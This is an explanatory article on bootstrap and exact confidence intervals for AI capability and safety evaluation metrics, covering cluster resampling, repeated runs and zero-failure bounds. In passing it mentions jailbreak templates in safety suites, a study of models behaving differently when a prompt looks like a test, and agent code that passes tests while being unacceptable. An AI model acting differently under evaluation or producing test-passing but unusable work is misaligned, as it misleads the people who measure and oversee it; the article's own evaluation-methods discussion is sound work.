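# Bootstrap confidence regions for AI capability and safety metrics

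## How the bootstrap turns evaluation items into a confidence region

To evaluate an AI model, a developer or outside tester gives it a set of items (prompts, questions or tasks), grades its outputs, and computes metrics from the grades, such as accuracy on mathematics problems or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. Evaluators call the set a suite or benchmark. Another set of equally suitable items would have given somewhat different scores, so a careful tester reports each score with an error bar.

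The bootstrap is a common way to compute error bars. The tester draws new sets at random from the items already graded, allowing repeats, recomputes the metrics on each set, and measures how much they vary. The spread gives a confidence interval for one metric, or a confidence region for several metrics together.

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed the bootstrap as a more dependable and more widely applicable alternative to the older jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with one observation left out at a time. AI evaluation software now includes the bootstrap. For example, *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes an open-source framework for very large evaluations that attaches a bootstrap interval to every metric, from exact-match accuracy to the grades that one language model gives another.

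### From a table of results to an interval

Suppose a safety suite mixes harmful requests, which the model should refuse, with harmless ones, which it should answer. Six of its items might look like this:

| Item | Request | Model refused? | Handled correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | yes | yes |
| 2 | harmful | no | no |
| 3 | harmful | yes | yes |
| 4 | harmless | no | yes |
| 5 | harmless | yes | no |
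| 6 | harmless | no | yes |

If these six were the whole suite, one random draw of six items with repeats might pick items 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Item 2 now counts twice and item 4 has dropped out. The metrics move as follows (F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the refusals that were warranted, and the harmful requests that met with a refusal):

| Metric | Original items | Resampled items |
|---|---|---|
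| Accuracy | 4/6 = 67% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 2/3 = 67% | 2/4 = 50% |
| False refusal rate on harmless requests | 1/3 = 33% | 1/2 = 50% |
| F1 of refusals | 67% | 57% |

The second copy of item 2 lowered accuracy, the refusal rate and F1 together. Real metrics move together in the same way, so the bootstrap has to resample each item's whole row of results. The number of harmful requests also rose from three to four, so the resampling captures variation in the denominators of the ratios as well as in their numerators.

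The full procedure, for a suite of n items, is short:

1. Draw n items from the suite at random, with replacement.
2. Carry over each drawn item's whole row of results, as many times as the item came up.
3. Recompute every metric on the new table.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times, where B is usually 1,000 or 10,000.
5. For one metric, sort its B values and read off an interval. For several, treat each resample as a point with one coordinate per metric, and find a region that holds 95% of the B points.

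This is the item bootstrap. It needs no new calls to the model, since every step reuses grades that the tester already has.

The tester wants to know how far the observed score tends to fall from the true one, but measuring this directly would take many fresh suites from the same population of items. Efron replaced the unknown population with the sample, giving each of the n observations a probability of 1/n. The true score of this stand-in population is the observed score, so the gap between resampled and observed scores can estimate the gap between observed and true scores. Efron's examples used observations on a line or in a plane, but he noted that the theory does not depend on this, so a row of ten results can serve as a single observation.

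The resampled scores cluster around the observed score, even if the true score is different. If the suite happened to contain easy items, every resample is drawn from those same items, so more resampling won't bring the estimate closer to the true score.

For plain accuracy, the bootstrap gives the same standard error as the familiar formula. Efron's simplest example is data made up of zeros and ones, where the bootstrap variance is exactly p(1 − p)/n, with p the observed share of ones. A model that gets 80% on 400 items therefore has a standard error of two percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 84%. The bootstrap is more useful for nonlinear metrics, meaning those that are not plain averages of item scores, such as ratios, F1, or a value read off a fitted curve. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives an example from his work at Google,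 where an estimate of advertising effects came from two regression models chained together. The team used the bootstrap because a formula for the standard error was possible in theory but hard to derive, and they would have had to derive it again whenever the models changed.

### Coverage, and three ways to read off an interval

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the method that produced the interval. Any single interval, such as 76% to 84%, either contains the model's true score or doesn't. A method's coverage is how often its intervals would contain the true value if the tester repeated the whole evaluation with new items each time. The nominal level, usually 95%, is the coverage the method is supposed to have. One evaluation yields only one interval, which isn't enough to measure coverage, so statisticians check it by simulation. They choose the true value, generate thousands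 of datasets, compute an interval from each, and count how many intervals contain that value.

The percentile interval, the simplest of the common types, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the B resampled values. It partly adjusts for a lopsided distribution, though Hesterberg found that it makes only about a third of the needed correction in one of his examples. Some textbooks use the name "basic" for the interval that reflects the percentile interval around the estimate, extending as far above the estimate as the percentile interval extends below it, and vice versa. The basic interval performed worst of all the types in his simulations.

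The studentized interval, or bootstrap t, scales each resample's deviation from the original metric by that resample's own standard error. Write m for the metric and s for its standard error on the original items, and m* and s* for the same quantities on a resample. The tester computes t* = (m* − m)/s* for every resample, finds the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*, and sets the interval from m − t*₉₇.₅ · s to m − t*₂.₅ · s. Because the percentiles are subtracted, the upper one gives the lower end of the interval. Efron suggested in 1979 that the bootstrap should work better on a standardised quantity than on a raw one. The drawback is that every resample needs a standard error. Where no formula exists, the tester has to run a second bootstrap inside each resample. With 1,000 outer resamples and 100 inner ones for each, that takes 101,000 recomputations of the metric.

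The BCa ("bias-corrected and accelerated") interval uses the same sorted list of resampled values as the percentile interval, but takes its ends from percentiles that depend on two numbers. The bias correction z₀ is calculated from the share of resampled values that fall below the original estimate. The acceleration a measures how the metric's spread changes with its level, and is calculated by recomputing the metric with one item left out at a time. The lower end is at the percentile Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the upper end uses +1.96 in place of −1.96. When z₀ and a are both zero, the result is the percentile interval. If 54% of resampled values fall below the estimate (z₀ = 0.1) and a is 0.02, the interval runs from the 4.5th to the 98.8th percentile.

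The choice of interval method matters most for skewed data. Hesterberg simulated averages from an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail, as task completion times and costs often do. He calculated how many observations each method needs for its error rate on each side to come within a tenth of the intended 2.5% (between 2.25% and 2.75%). The studentized interval needed 101 observations, the percentile interval 2,383 and the ordinary textbook t interval 4,815. Accuracy near 50% has almost no skew, so the methods differ much less there.

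Singh (1981), in *On the Asymptotic Accuracy of Efron's Bootstrap*, proved that the bootstrap approximates the distribution of a standardised average better than the normal curve does when the data are non-lattice, meaning they are not confined to an evenly spaced grid. Right-or-wrong grades are confined to such a grid, so this result is not a reason to prefer the bootstrap when the metric is plain accuracy.

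### More resamples are not more data

B is the number of times the computer repeats the resampling, and n is the number of evaluation items. Raising B reduces simulation noise. With B = 1,000, the 2.5th percentile is roughly the 25th smallest value, which typically falls between the 2nd and 3rd percentiles of the distribution that endless resampling would give. With B = 10,000, the simulation error is about a third as large. Hesterberg considers 1,000 adequate for quick work and advises 10,000 or more where accuracy matters. As B grows, the interval's width settles at a value that depends on n and on how much the items' results vary. For an average, halving that width takes about four times as many items.

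Treating bootstrap resamples as new data can produce many false positives. In *Benchmaxxing Series*, a set of blog posts on statistical abuses in model evaluation, cstorm125 (2026) simulated a 4,000-question benchmark on which a model and an exact copy of it each answered every question eight times. The flawed procedure makes 30 resamples of those answers and divides their spread by √30, as though they were 30 new runs of the models. Over 2,000 simulated benchmarks, it found a "significant" difference between the model and its copy 40.2% of the time. A sound test at the 5% level should do so about 5% of the time, and a paired t-test on the same answers did so 4.8% of the time.

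A tester can still use a different resample size for planning. Drawing 400 items at a time from a pilot suite of 100 shows roughly how wide the interval would be on a suite of 400, but that interval is too narrow to report for the 100-item suite.

### When the method is valid, and where it breaks

The resampled units must be independent draws from the population of interest, but in practice they may be neither independent nor representative of that population. *Assessing Individual Change Without Knowing the Test Properties* resamples one person's answers to a psychological test, and states explicitly that this is reasonable if the test's items adequately cover the trait in question. AI benchmarks rely on a similar assumption. Benchmark developers rarely draw items at random from a list of all relevant tasks, because no such list exists.

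Singh gave the standard example of the bootstrap failing when observations are not independent, and Lahiri's textbook chapter *Bootstrap Methods* works through it. When neighbouring observations are correlated, resampling them one at a time removes the correlations, and the bootstrap distribution converges to a normal distribution with the wrong variance. If each value in a sequence is a fresh random number plus half of the next random number, and those random numbers have variance 1, the average of n values has a true variance of about 2.25/n, but the bootstrap gives 1.25/n. A nominal 95% interval then covers the truth about 86% of the time, however long the sequence is. In evaluation suites, the correlated items are usually questions that share a passage or a template, and the usual remedy is to resample whole groups of them.

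The metric must also vary smoothly with the data, so that a small change in the mix of items changes the score by a small and roughly proportional amount. Maxima violate this condition badly. *Some asymptotic theory for the bootstrap* (Bickel and Freedman, 1981) gives the original analysis, and *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations* (Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet, 1997) gives a version of it. A resample contains the largest observation with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which tends to 63% as n grows, as *Counterexamples to the Bootstrap* derives. So about 63% of the resampled maxima equal the observed maximum, and none exceed it. If the tester wants the upper limit of a continuous score, such as the worst harm rating a model could receive, the percentile interval stops at the worst rating observed so far and always misses the true limit.

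The bootstrap can also fail when a metric has a kink. Bickel and colleagues give the example of the absolute value of an average, where the bootstrap works if the true average is away from zero and fails if it is zero. The same problem can arise when an evaluator reports the absolute gap in refusal rates between two groups of users. If the true gap is zero, nearly all the resampled gaps are above zero, and on a large enough suite the percentile interval will exclude zero.

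The other classic failure occurs when the true parameter lies on a boundary of its allowed range. *A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (Andrews 1997; journal version *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary*, Andrews 2000) considers a normal mean that cannot be negative, estimated by the sample average or zero, whichever is larger. When the true mean is zero, the estimate equals zero half the time. The bootstrap should reproduce that one-half, but *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017) explains that the share of zeros among the resamples is itself random and can take any value between 0 and 1, however large the sample. The same problem arises for a model that is only guessing if its score subtracts the guessing rate and rounds negatives up to zero. Despite this error, the two percentile intervals that Andrews studied cover the true value more often than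 the nominal level. A separate problem at the same boundary occurs when no failures are observed, because every resample then also has zero failures and the interval has no width.

Most of these cases have fixes. The most general is to draw fewer than n observations per resample. Bickel and colleagues report that this has worked in all known realistic examples of bootstrap failure. It loses some precision where the ordinary bootstrap would have worked.

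Finally, the bootstrap requires enough units. Hesterberg says its reputation as a tool for small samples is backward. For an average, the resampled spread is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and the percentile interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the spread itself. On well-behaved normal data, his figures for the two effects together imply that a nominal 95% interval covers about 85% of the time with five observations, 90% with ten and 94% with eighty. The relevant n is the number of units in each group that the tester resamples separately. Hesterberg's example is a British welfare survey with two people in each stratum, for which the bootstrap standard error would have been 29% too small, however many strata there were. A suite with hundreds of categories and two items in each would have the same problem if the tester resampled within categories.

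### Several metrics, and which true value

Evaluators usually report more than one metric. If a report gives five metrics, each with a 95% interval, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five intervals contain their true values is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With twenty metrics it is 36%. Joint coverage is how often all the true values fall inside the region together. A reader who takes every interval in a table of scores as sound is relying on joint coverage, which the intervals usually don't provide.

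Metrics computed from the same items are rarely independent. The joint coverage of five exact 95% intervals can be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on how strongly the errors move together. Resampling whole rows preserves this dependence, so the cloud of B points shows which metrics rise and fall together, and the tester can size a joint region of any shape to fit the cloud.

The true value that the region is meant to contain can be defined in two ways. The fixed-benchmark target is the score the model would get on these same items with unlimited runs (attempts) per item. The new-task target is its average score over the wider population of tasks that the items represent. Resampling items gives a region for the new-task target. In cstorm125's simulation, resampling the questions gave one model an interval of ±1.58 percentage points, while resampling its repeated answers to the same questions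 gave ±0.81.

Evaluators and statisticians disagree about how to address the bootstrap's weaknesses. Some would keep it but have testers resample the right unit, which is often a whole group of related items together with all their runs. Others would replace it with exact or Bayesian intervals, especially when suites are small or failures are rare. A third group argues that the largest errors come from outside the items, for example from a poor match between the tasks and real work, and that resampling the items cannot measure them.

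## The case for the bootstrap when whole groups of related items are resampled

Defenders of the bootstrap concede that resampling single items often gives intervals that are too narrow, but they attribute this to the choice of resampling unit. A reading-comprehension suite may ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of them wrong together. The passages are the independent draws, so the tester should resample whole passages with all their questions, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A cluster is any group of items whose results are correlated because they share a source, passage, template or task family. An item together with all its runs is also a cluster.

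*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a stress test of language models that grade other models for safety, gives a short proof for items that each appear in several altered versions. All the results from one item go into a single row. The rows are independent, so resampling them gives valid intervals as the number of items grows, however the results within each row are correlated.

The cluster bootstrap also keeps the main convenience of the item bootstrap, since it handles nonlinear metrics without a new formula for each.

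### How correlated items inflate the variance

Suppose a suite has G clusters of m items each, for a total of n = Gm items. Every item score has variance σ², two scores from the same cluster have correlation ρ, and scores from different clusters are uncorrelated. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Clustering has no effect when ρ = 0, but when ρ = 1 all the items in a cluster get the same score, so each cluster gives only as much information as one item.

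The variance of the total score in one cluster has m terms equal to σ² and m(m − 1) covariances equal to ρσ². These add up to mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The G clusters are independent, so their variances add, and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The item bootstrap estimates only σ²/n. The bracketed factor is the variance inflation, which survey statisticians call the design effect and economists call the Moulton factor.

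For a suite of 500 items in 50 clusters of 10, with an accuracy of 0.6 and ρ = 0.3, resampling single items gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The variance inflation is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 items carry as much information as about 135 independent ones. The true standard error is √3.7 = 1.92 times as large, or 4.2 points. The nominal 95% interval from the item bootstrap extends 4.3 points either side of the score, which is only 1.02 true standard errors. If the estimate is normally distributed, that interval covers the true accuracy about 69% of the time.

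Writing unlimited questions about the same 50 passages would only reduce the standard error from 4.2 points to √(ρσ²/G), or 3.8. Spreading the original 500 questions over 500 passages would reduce it to 2.2.

MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn economists in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that large clusters are dangerous even when ρ looks negligible. With 800 items per cluster, a ρ of 0.005 multiplies the variance by five.

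### Clustered standard errors, and whether they make the bootstrap unnecessary

A tester can also correct for clusters with a formula. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language model evaluation and computed them for Anthropic models on three suites. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each passage. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last two columns below are derived from Miller's figures and assume that the clusters in each suite are equal in size, which is only roughly true of DROP and RACE-H.

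| Suite | Items | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Implied ρ | Coverage of ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 | 48% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 93% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 | 70% |

MGSM has almost the same cluster size and correlation as the worked example, so coverage near 70% is realistic for a well-known benchmark.

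Miller's formula computes the variance by summing the items' deviations from the average score within each cluster, squaring those totals, adding the squares and dividing by n². If the items in a cluster tend to fail together, their deviations add up and the squared totals are large. If the items are unrelated, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. With clusters of equal size and many resamples, the cluster bootstrap gives nearly the same variance as the formula.

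For plain accuracy, then, the bootstrap buys nothing. Miller regards it as "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used".

The job-search company Indeed replied on its engineering blog in July 2026. It largely agreed about accuracy. In its simulations, coverage was 94.7% for a normal approximation and 95.2% for the cluster bootstrap, with intervals of almost identical width. But it argued that Miller's exceptions are common, because average latency and average cost have skewed distributions and many metrics have no convenient formula. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, has a standard formula for one run per item, but Indeed knew of no clean extension to several runs. The cluster bootstrap handled several runs without any change. With 200 items and five runs each, its coverage for κ was 94.3%, or 94.8% with the BCa correction.

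The bootstrap's advantage here is more about saving labour than improving accuracy. A statistician can usually derive a clustered standard error for a smooth metric with the delta method, which approximates the metric by a straight line near the observed value. In practice, testers use the formula they know. Miller's paper gives the example of the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the formula for right-or-wrong scores to every suite, including those scored by F1, where it tends to give intervals that are too wide. The same report ignored clusters on the reading suites, which makes intervals too narrow. A cluster bootstrap would have avoided both errors if the testers had specified which items shared a passage.

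### Repeated runs of the same items

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so testers often run each item several times. Each item is then a cluster of runs. In a simulation by Indeed, a model sorted inputs into four categories and was right 70% of the time on a single run. The simulation generated 2,000 evaluations of 200 items and compared five ways of building a 95% interval for that accuracy. The first method used one run per item and the others used five.

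| Method | Coverage | Width of interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Item bootstrap, one run per item | 96.0% | 12.7 |
| Cluster bootstrap: resample items, keep all five runs | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Hierarchical bootstrap: resample items, then runs within each | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Resample items, keep one random run of each | 100% | 12.7 |
| Take the majority answer of five runs, then resample items | 0% | 8.9 |

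An item's average over five runs varies because some items are harder than others and because runs of the same item differ by chance. The spread of the 200 item averages reflects both, so the cluster bootstrap works without resampling the runs within each item.

The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the runs within each item, so it counts most of the run-to-run noise twice. With k runs per item, and in units of the total variance σ², the variance of each item's average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Resampling the runs adds about (1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k². In Indeed's simulation ρ was about 0.025, so with five runs the two terms are 0.220 and 0.156, which sum to 0.376. The hierarchical intervals should therefore be √(0.376/0.220) = 1.31 times as wide as the cluster intervals, as the simulation found.

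Keeping one random run gives the spread of a single-run estimate, but the interval is centred on the average of five runs, which is much more precise. The interval is therefore about twice as wide as it should be.

The majority vote fails because it changes the quantity being estimated. If a model answers a two-option question correctly 70% of the time, the majority of three independent runs is right 78% of the time, and the majority of five is right 84% of the time. The interval is therefore centered around the accuracy of the vote and misses the single-run accuracy. Coverage was still 95.3% with two runs, because breaking ties at random makes a vote of two equivalent to a single run, but it was only 6.7% with three. For a product that takes a majority vote, the accuracy of the vote is the right target.

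A ρ of 0.025 is very low, and it exaggerates the fault of the hierarchical bootstrap. Indeed also ran five small open models on mathematics and biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and estimated ρ for the gain each model got from reasoning step by step before answering. The estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.89, and at 0.89 the hierarchical interval would be only 1% wider than the cluster interval.

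The same estimates show how much repeated runs narrow the interval. Using k runs multiplies its width by √((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k), which never falls below √ρ. Five runs cut the width to 46% of its single-run value where ρ was 0.02, but only to 97% where it was 0.89. In Miller's example, item difficulties are spread evenly from impossible to certain, which corresponds to ρ = 1/3. A second run then cuts the variance by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by two thirds. Indeed recommends starting with three to five runs, partly because estimating ρ requires several.

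### Why another simulation favoured the hierarchical bootstrap

Anglin (June 2026) reached a different conclusion in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. The setting was psychology, where a language model might label many statements from each therapist. Anglin simulated a population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each and a classifier that was right 90% of the time on average, but more often for some people than for others (ρ about 0.1). Anglin then drew 1,000 samples for each number of people from 5 to 50, with about 3 texts per person in one design and about 30 in the other.

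With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the hierarchical bootstrap had 94.7% coverage and the cluster bootstrap only 91.7%. Both versions added an invented person with one correct and one incorrect label, which made a resample less likely to contain no errors. Anglin calls this small correction regularisation. A standard interval that ignored the clusters had about 65% coverage across the range of sample sizes.

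The number of clusters explains most of the disagreement. Anglin had 20 clusters and Indeed had 200. The small-sample errors that Hesterberg described apply to clusters as well as items. For well-behaved data, they reduce coverage to about 93% with 20 clusters and hardly matter with 200. The double counting in the hierarchical bootstrap has the opposite effect, widening the interval by 11% with ρ = 0.1 and 30 texts per person.

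The table compares this simple arithmetic with the two simulations.

| | Clusters | Runs or texts per cluster | ρ | Cluster bootstrap: expected, simulated | Hierarchical bootstrap: expected, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | 200 | 5 | 0.025 | 95%, 95.2% | 99%, 98.9% |
| Anglin | 20 | about 30 | about 0.1 | 93%, 91.7% | 95%, 94.7% |

The arithmetic assumes equal-sized clusters and symmetric data, and it leaves out the invented person. Accuracy near 90% has a skewed distribution, which probably explains part of the gap in Anglin's cluster result.

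On this reading, the hierarchical bootstrap did well with 20 people because two errors cancelled, and how closely they cancel depends on cluster size. With three texts per person, double counting widens the interval by 22%, which is too much. Anglin found that the hierarchical bootstrap's coverage stayed above 95% in that design, while the regularised cluster bootstrap's coverage was close to the nominal level, and recommends the cluster version for that design. With 500 texts per person, double counting would widen the interval by less than 1%, and the hierarchical intervals would fall short of nominal coverage by nearly as much as the cluster intervals.

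Older work on nested data supports the same conclusion. According to Indeed's summary, Field and Welsh compared the two methods in 2007 and found that the cluster bootstrap underestimated the variance when there were few clusters, while the two-stage version had excess variation. Saravanan et al. (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, promoted the hierarchical method for recordings of many neurons from few animals, and ran simulations partly because earlier critics had called it too conservative. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) points out that sampling within a cluster can also pick the same observation twice, which makes the members of small clusters look more alike than they are and biases estimates of the intraclass correlation upwards. It recommends resampling only the top level.

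*Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021), which describes a software package, gives the common advice to choose a resampling scheme that mimics how the data arose. When chance enters through both the choice of items and the runs, the hierarchical method follows this advice only imperfectly. It resamples at both levels, as the advice seems to suggest, but it uses observed item averages in place of the true ones, and the observed averages already contain noise from the runs.

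### When there are too few clusters

The main weakness of the cluster bootstrap is that its sample size is the number of clusters rather than the much larger number of items. A suite of 5,000 items in 10 task families has a sample size of 10. For well-behaved data, a nominal 95% percentile interval then covers the true value about 90% of the time, as it would with ten independent items. With the 50 clusters in the worked example, coverage is about 94%. Coverage is worse when scores are skewed or clusters vary greatly in size.

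Recent evaluations are often near the lower end of this range. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, includes a model in its statistical analysis only if the model's results cover at least 20 source clusters. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) resamples 24 source tables in one analysis and 29 base tasks in another. The resampling unit is sensible in both papers, and the intervals are surely better than item-level ones. But even under good conditions, intervals from 20 to 29 clusters contain the true value only about 93% of the time.

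*Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) measured the coverage shortfall in its own design, which had 40 clusters and ten simultaneous comparisons. It used a variant of the cluster bootstrap that multiplies each cluster's contribution by a random number from a normal distribution. All ten limits held in 90.6% to 93.5% of simulations, depending on the setting, against a target of 95%. Limits based on the t distribution and adjusted for the ten comparisons held in 96.4% to 97.6%.

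Rare outcomes add another difficulty. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studied whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, using 20 items with 84 outputs each. For one effect on harmful compliance, the standard formula gave a p-value of 0.025 and a studentized cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The estimated effect kept its sign in 99.5% of resamples, but some resamples contained almost no harmful outputs, which made their standard errors unstable. The paper treats 0.025 as its main result. With 20 clusters and a rare outcome, neither p-value deserves much trust, since the formula also relies on a large sample.

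The simplest fix is to use the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. With 10 clusters, the interval then extends 2.26 standard errors either side instead of 1.96. In Anglin's results for 20 people with 30 texts each, an analytic interval that adjusted only for the variance inflation had 93.0% coverage. Adding the t correction raised coverage to 94.7%, the same as the hierarchical bootstrap. The correction addresses the cause of the shortfall, so it should keep working when the clusters are larger.

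Economists have studied this problem for longer. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including the wild cluster bootstrap among the methods used in most cases. It keeps every cluster and randomly flips the signs of the residuals (the gaps between observed and fitted values), with all residuals in a cluster flipping together. It usually beats resampling clusters, but it only works for regression models, so a tester could use it for an average score but not for F1. They also describe a jackknife that leaves out one cluster at a time. Among the standard formulas, it tends to give the most reliable tests, though they are sometimes overcautious. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) warns that the classic wild bootstrap still becomes less reliable when clusters are few or very unequal. One remedy it discusses is to base the t distribution on an effective number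 of clusters, which is lower than the actual number when a few clusters dominate. Bayesian hierarchical models are another option.

Sampling more clusters is better than applying any correction. Anglin calculates that 400 labelled texts, at 90% accuracy and ρ = 0.1, give a margin of ±4.3 points if 40 people supply 10 texts each and ±9.3 points if 8 people supply 50 each.

### Finding the independent unit

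The cluster bootstrap requires no assumption about correlations within a cluster, but the clusters must be independent of one another and the tester must know which items belong together. Testers can get the grouping wrong. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive AI graders are to the wording of their instructions, resampled items for most of its intervals and then checked whether items shared a source. An earlier version of the check used the items' names to infer the groups, and it treated all 250 factuality items and 130 preference items as unrelated. A field in the dataset showed that they came from 125 and 68 source records, respectively. The intervals meant to be source-level for those two tasks were therefore item-level. Correcting the analysis didn't change the paper's conclusions.

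Whether clustered items need a correction also depends on how the tester selected them. In an additional simulation, Anglin drew 1,200 texts from the whole population without first choosing people. The sample had about 2.6 texts per person, yet intervals that ignored the clusters still had a coverage of about 95%. Items from the same source don't need a correction if the tester selected each one independently from the full population, but they do if the tester picked the source first and then took several items from it, which is how most reading-comprehension suites are built.

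Resampling by a single grouping is sometimes not enough. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, studied this problem at Facebook, where every observation belongs both to a user and to an advertisement, search result or news story. They split real users into equivalent groups, so any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. With two weeks of search data, resampling single observations produced a significant difference nearly 50% of the time. Resampling users fixed this. But in simulations where a change to the site affected some advertisements positively and others negatively, resampling users alone could also fail, with coverage of 87.5% in one moderate case. A multiway bootstrap, which gives each user and each advertisement a random weight and weights each observation by the product of the two, corrected this, though its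 intervals were slightly too wide.

AI test suites have similar structures. MGSM's items fall into groups by problem and by language, and a safety suite may combine 30 harmful topics with 20 jailbreak templates (standard wordings meant to get around a model's refusals). Resampling topics while keeping the templates fixed is reasonable if those 20 templates are the only ones of interest. If they represent a wider class of attacks, the tester needs to resample them as well.

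The hardest case is when all items share a source. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same people or the same pipeline usually write all the questions in a benchmark, so the wordings are not independent draws. They tested seven small open models on eight tasks with 20 rewordings of each question, and resampled each question together with all its rewordings. Accuracy on the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 points, and the direction depended on the model and task. The original suite is a single cluster with respect to wording, and resampling cannot estimate variation between clusters from only one, so Jo and Wilson had to generate new wordings to measure it.

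### When wider intervals change a conclusion

Choosing the right resampling unit always matters for coverage, but it doesn't always change the conclusion a reader should draw. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models propose research ideas for each of 200 small groups of related papers. An AI judge compared the four proposals for each group in all six possible pairs, making 1,200 comparisons. The six comparisons in a group share the same papers and proposals, so they are not independent. In August 2026 the team reported intervals from resampling individual comparisons and from resampling whole groups.

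Resampling groups widened the models' intervals by 11% to 27%. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples under either method: GPT-5.2 first, then Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It held because neighbouring models' scores differed by at least 0.5, while even the wider intervals extended only about 0.17 either side of each score. The scores come from a fitted Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into strengths. The bootstrap was convenient here because the team only had to refit that model on each resample.

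Closer rankings are more fragile. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined whether MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were enough to detect, with 80% probability, a gap of the observed size between each of the top ten models and the next. When the questions were treated as independent, there were too few for four of the nine neighbouring pairs. Treating the benchmark's 14 subjects as clusters raised that number to six, and two pairs that had looked well separated needed more than three times as many questions.

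With only 14 clusters, the new figure is itself uncertain, and it is debatable which unit to resample. Resampling subjects makes sense if they are a sample from a wider range of subjects. If the score is only meant to describe performance on these 14, the tester should keep them fixed and resample questions within each one.

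## The case for exact and Bayesian intervals when suites are small or failures rare

Resampling whole clusters accounts for correlation between items, but it doesn't help when the suite contains no example of the outcome of interest. In such cases, supporters of exact and Bayesian methods would replace the bootstrap with an interval calculated from a probability model, which allows for outcomes that have not happened yet.

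### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model refuses all 300 harmful prompts in a safety suite. Every bootstrap resample will also contain zero failures, so the bootstrap interval for the failure rate is [0, 0]. The textbook normal-approximation formula gives the same interval.

The exact method looks for the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If the true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

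p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With no failures in 300 prompts, the bound is 1.0%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of prompts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires 2,995 prompts with no failures.

The zero-width interval substantially reduces coverage. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, about 22% of 300-prompt evaluations will have no failures, and the bootstrap interval will exclude the true rate in all of them, so its coverage can't exceed 78%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the ceiling is 26%. The interval is right less often for safer models, unless the true rate is exactly zero. The problem continues after the first failure. With one failure in 300, the percentile interval stops at 1.0%, while the exact two-sided interval reaches 1.8%.

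Exact methods still depend on which results count as independent. If the 300 prompts are 30 groups of 10 rewordings that always fail or pass together, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1.0% to 9.5%. In most real groups, the results are only partly correlated. With an intraclass correlation ρ of 0.3, a standard model for clustered counts (the beta-binomial, described below) gives a bound of 2.3%. But ρ can't be estimated from a suite with no failures, because the results don't vary. The tester has to take a value from similar suites or from a weaker model's failures on the same prompts, or else report the worst case of 9.5%.

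METR's *Research Update* (2025) originally included a zero-width confidence interval. METR, which tests advanced AI models, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks from two open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could accept without further work. The original chart gave this 0% a confidence interval of [0, 0]. METR replaced the chart a day after publication and stated in its changelog that the interval was incorrect.

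For 0 successes in 15, the exact two-sided interval reaches 22%. How often code that passes the tests is ready to use is even more uncertain, because only four of the 15 reviewed attempts passed. None of the four was acceptable as it stood, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 53% among passing attempts. These attempts show that code can pass the tests and still be unacceptable, but four are too few to estimate precisely how often that happens.

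### Three intervals for a single rate

If x of n independent items fail, the observed failure rate is p̂ = x/n, and the ordinary 95% interval is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where z = 1.96. This interval has zero width when p̂ is 0% or 100%, because its standard error is calculated from p̂.

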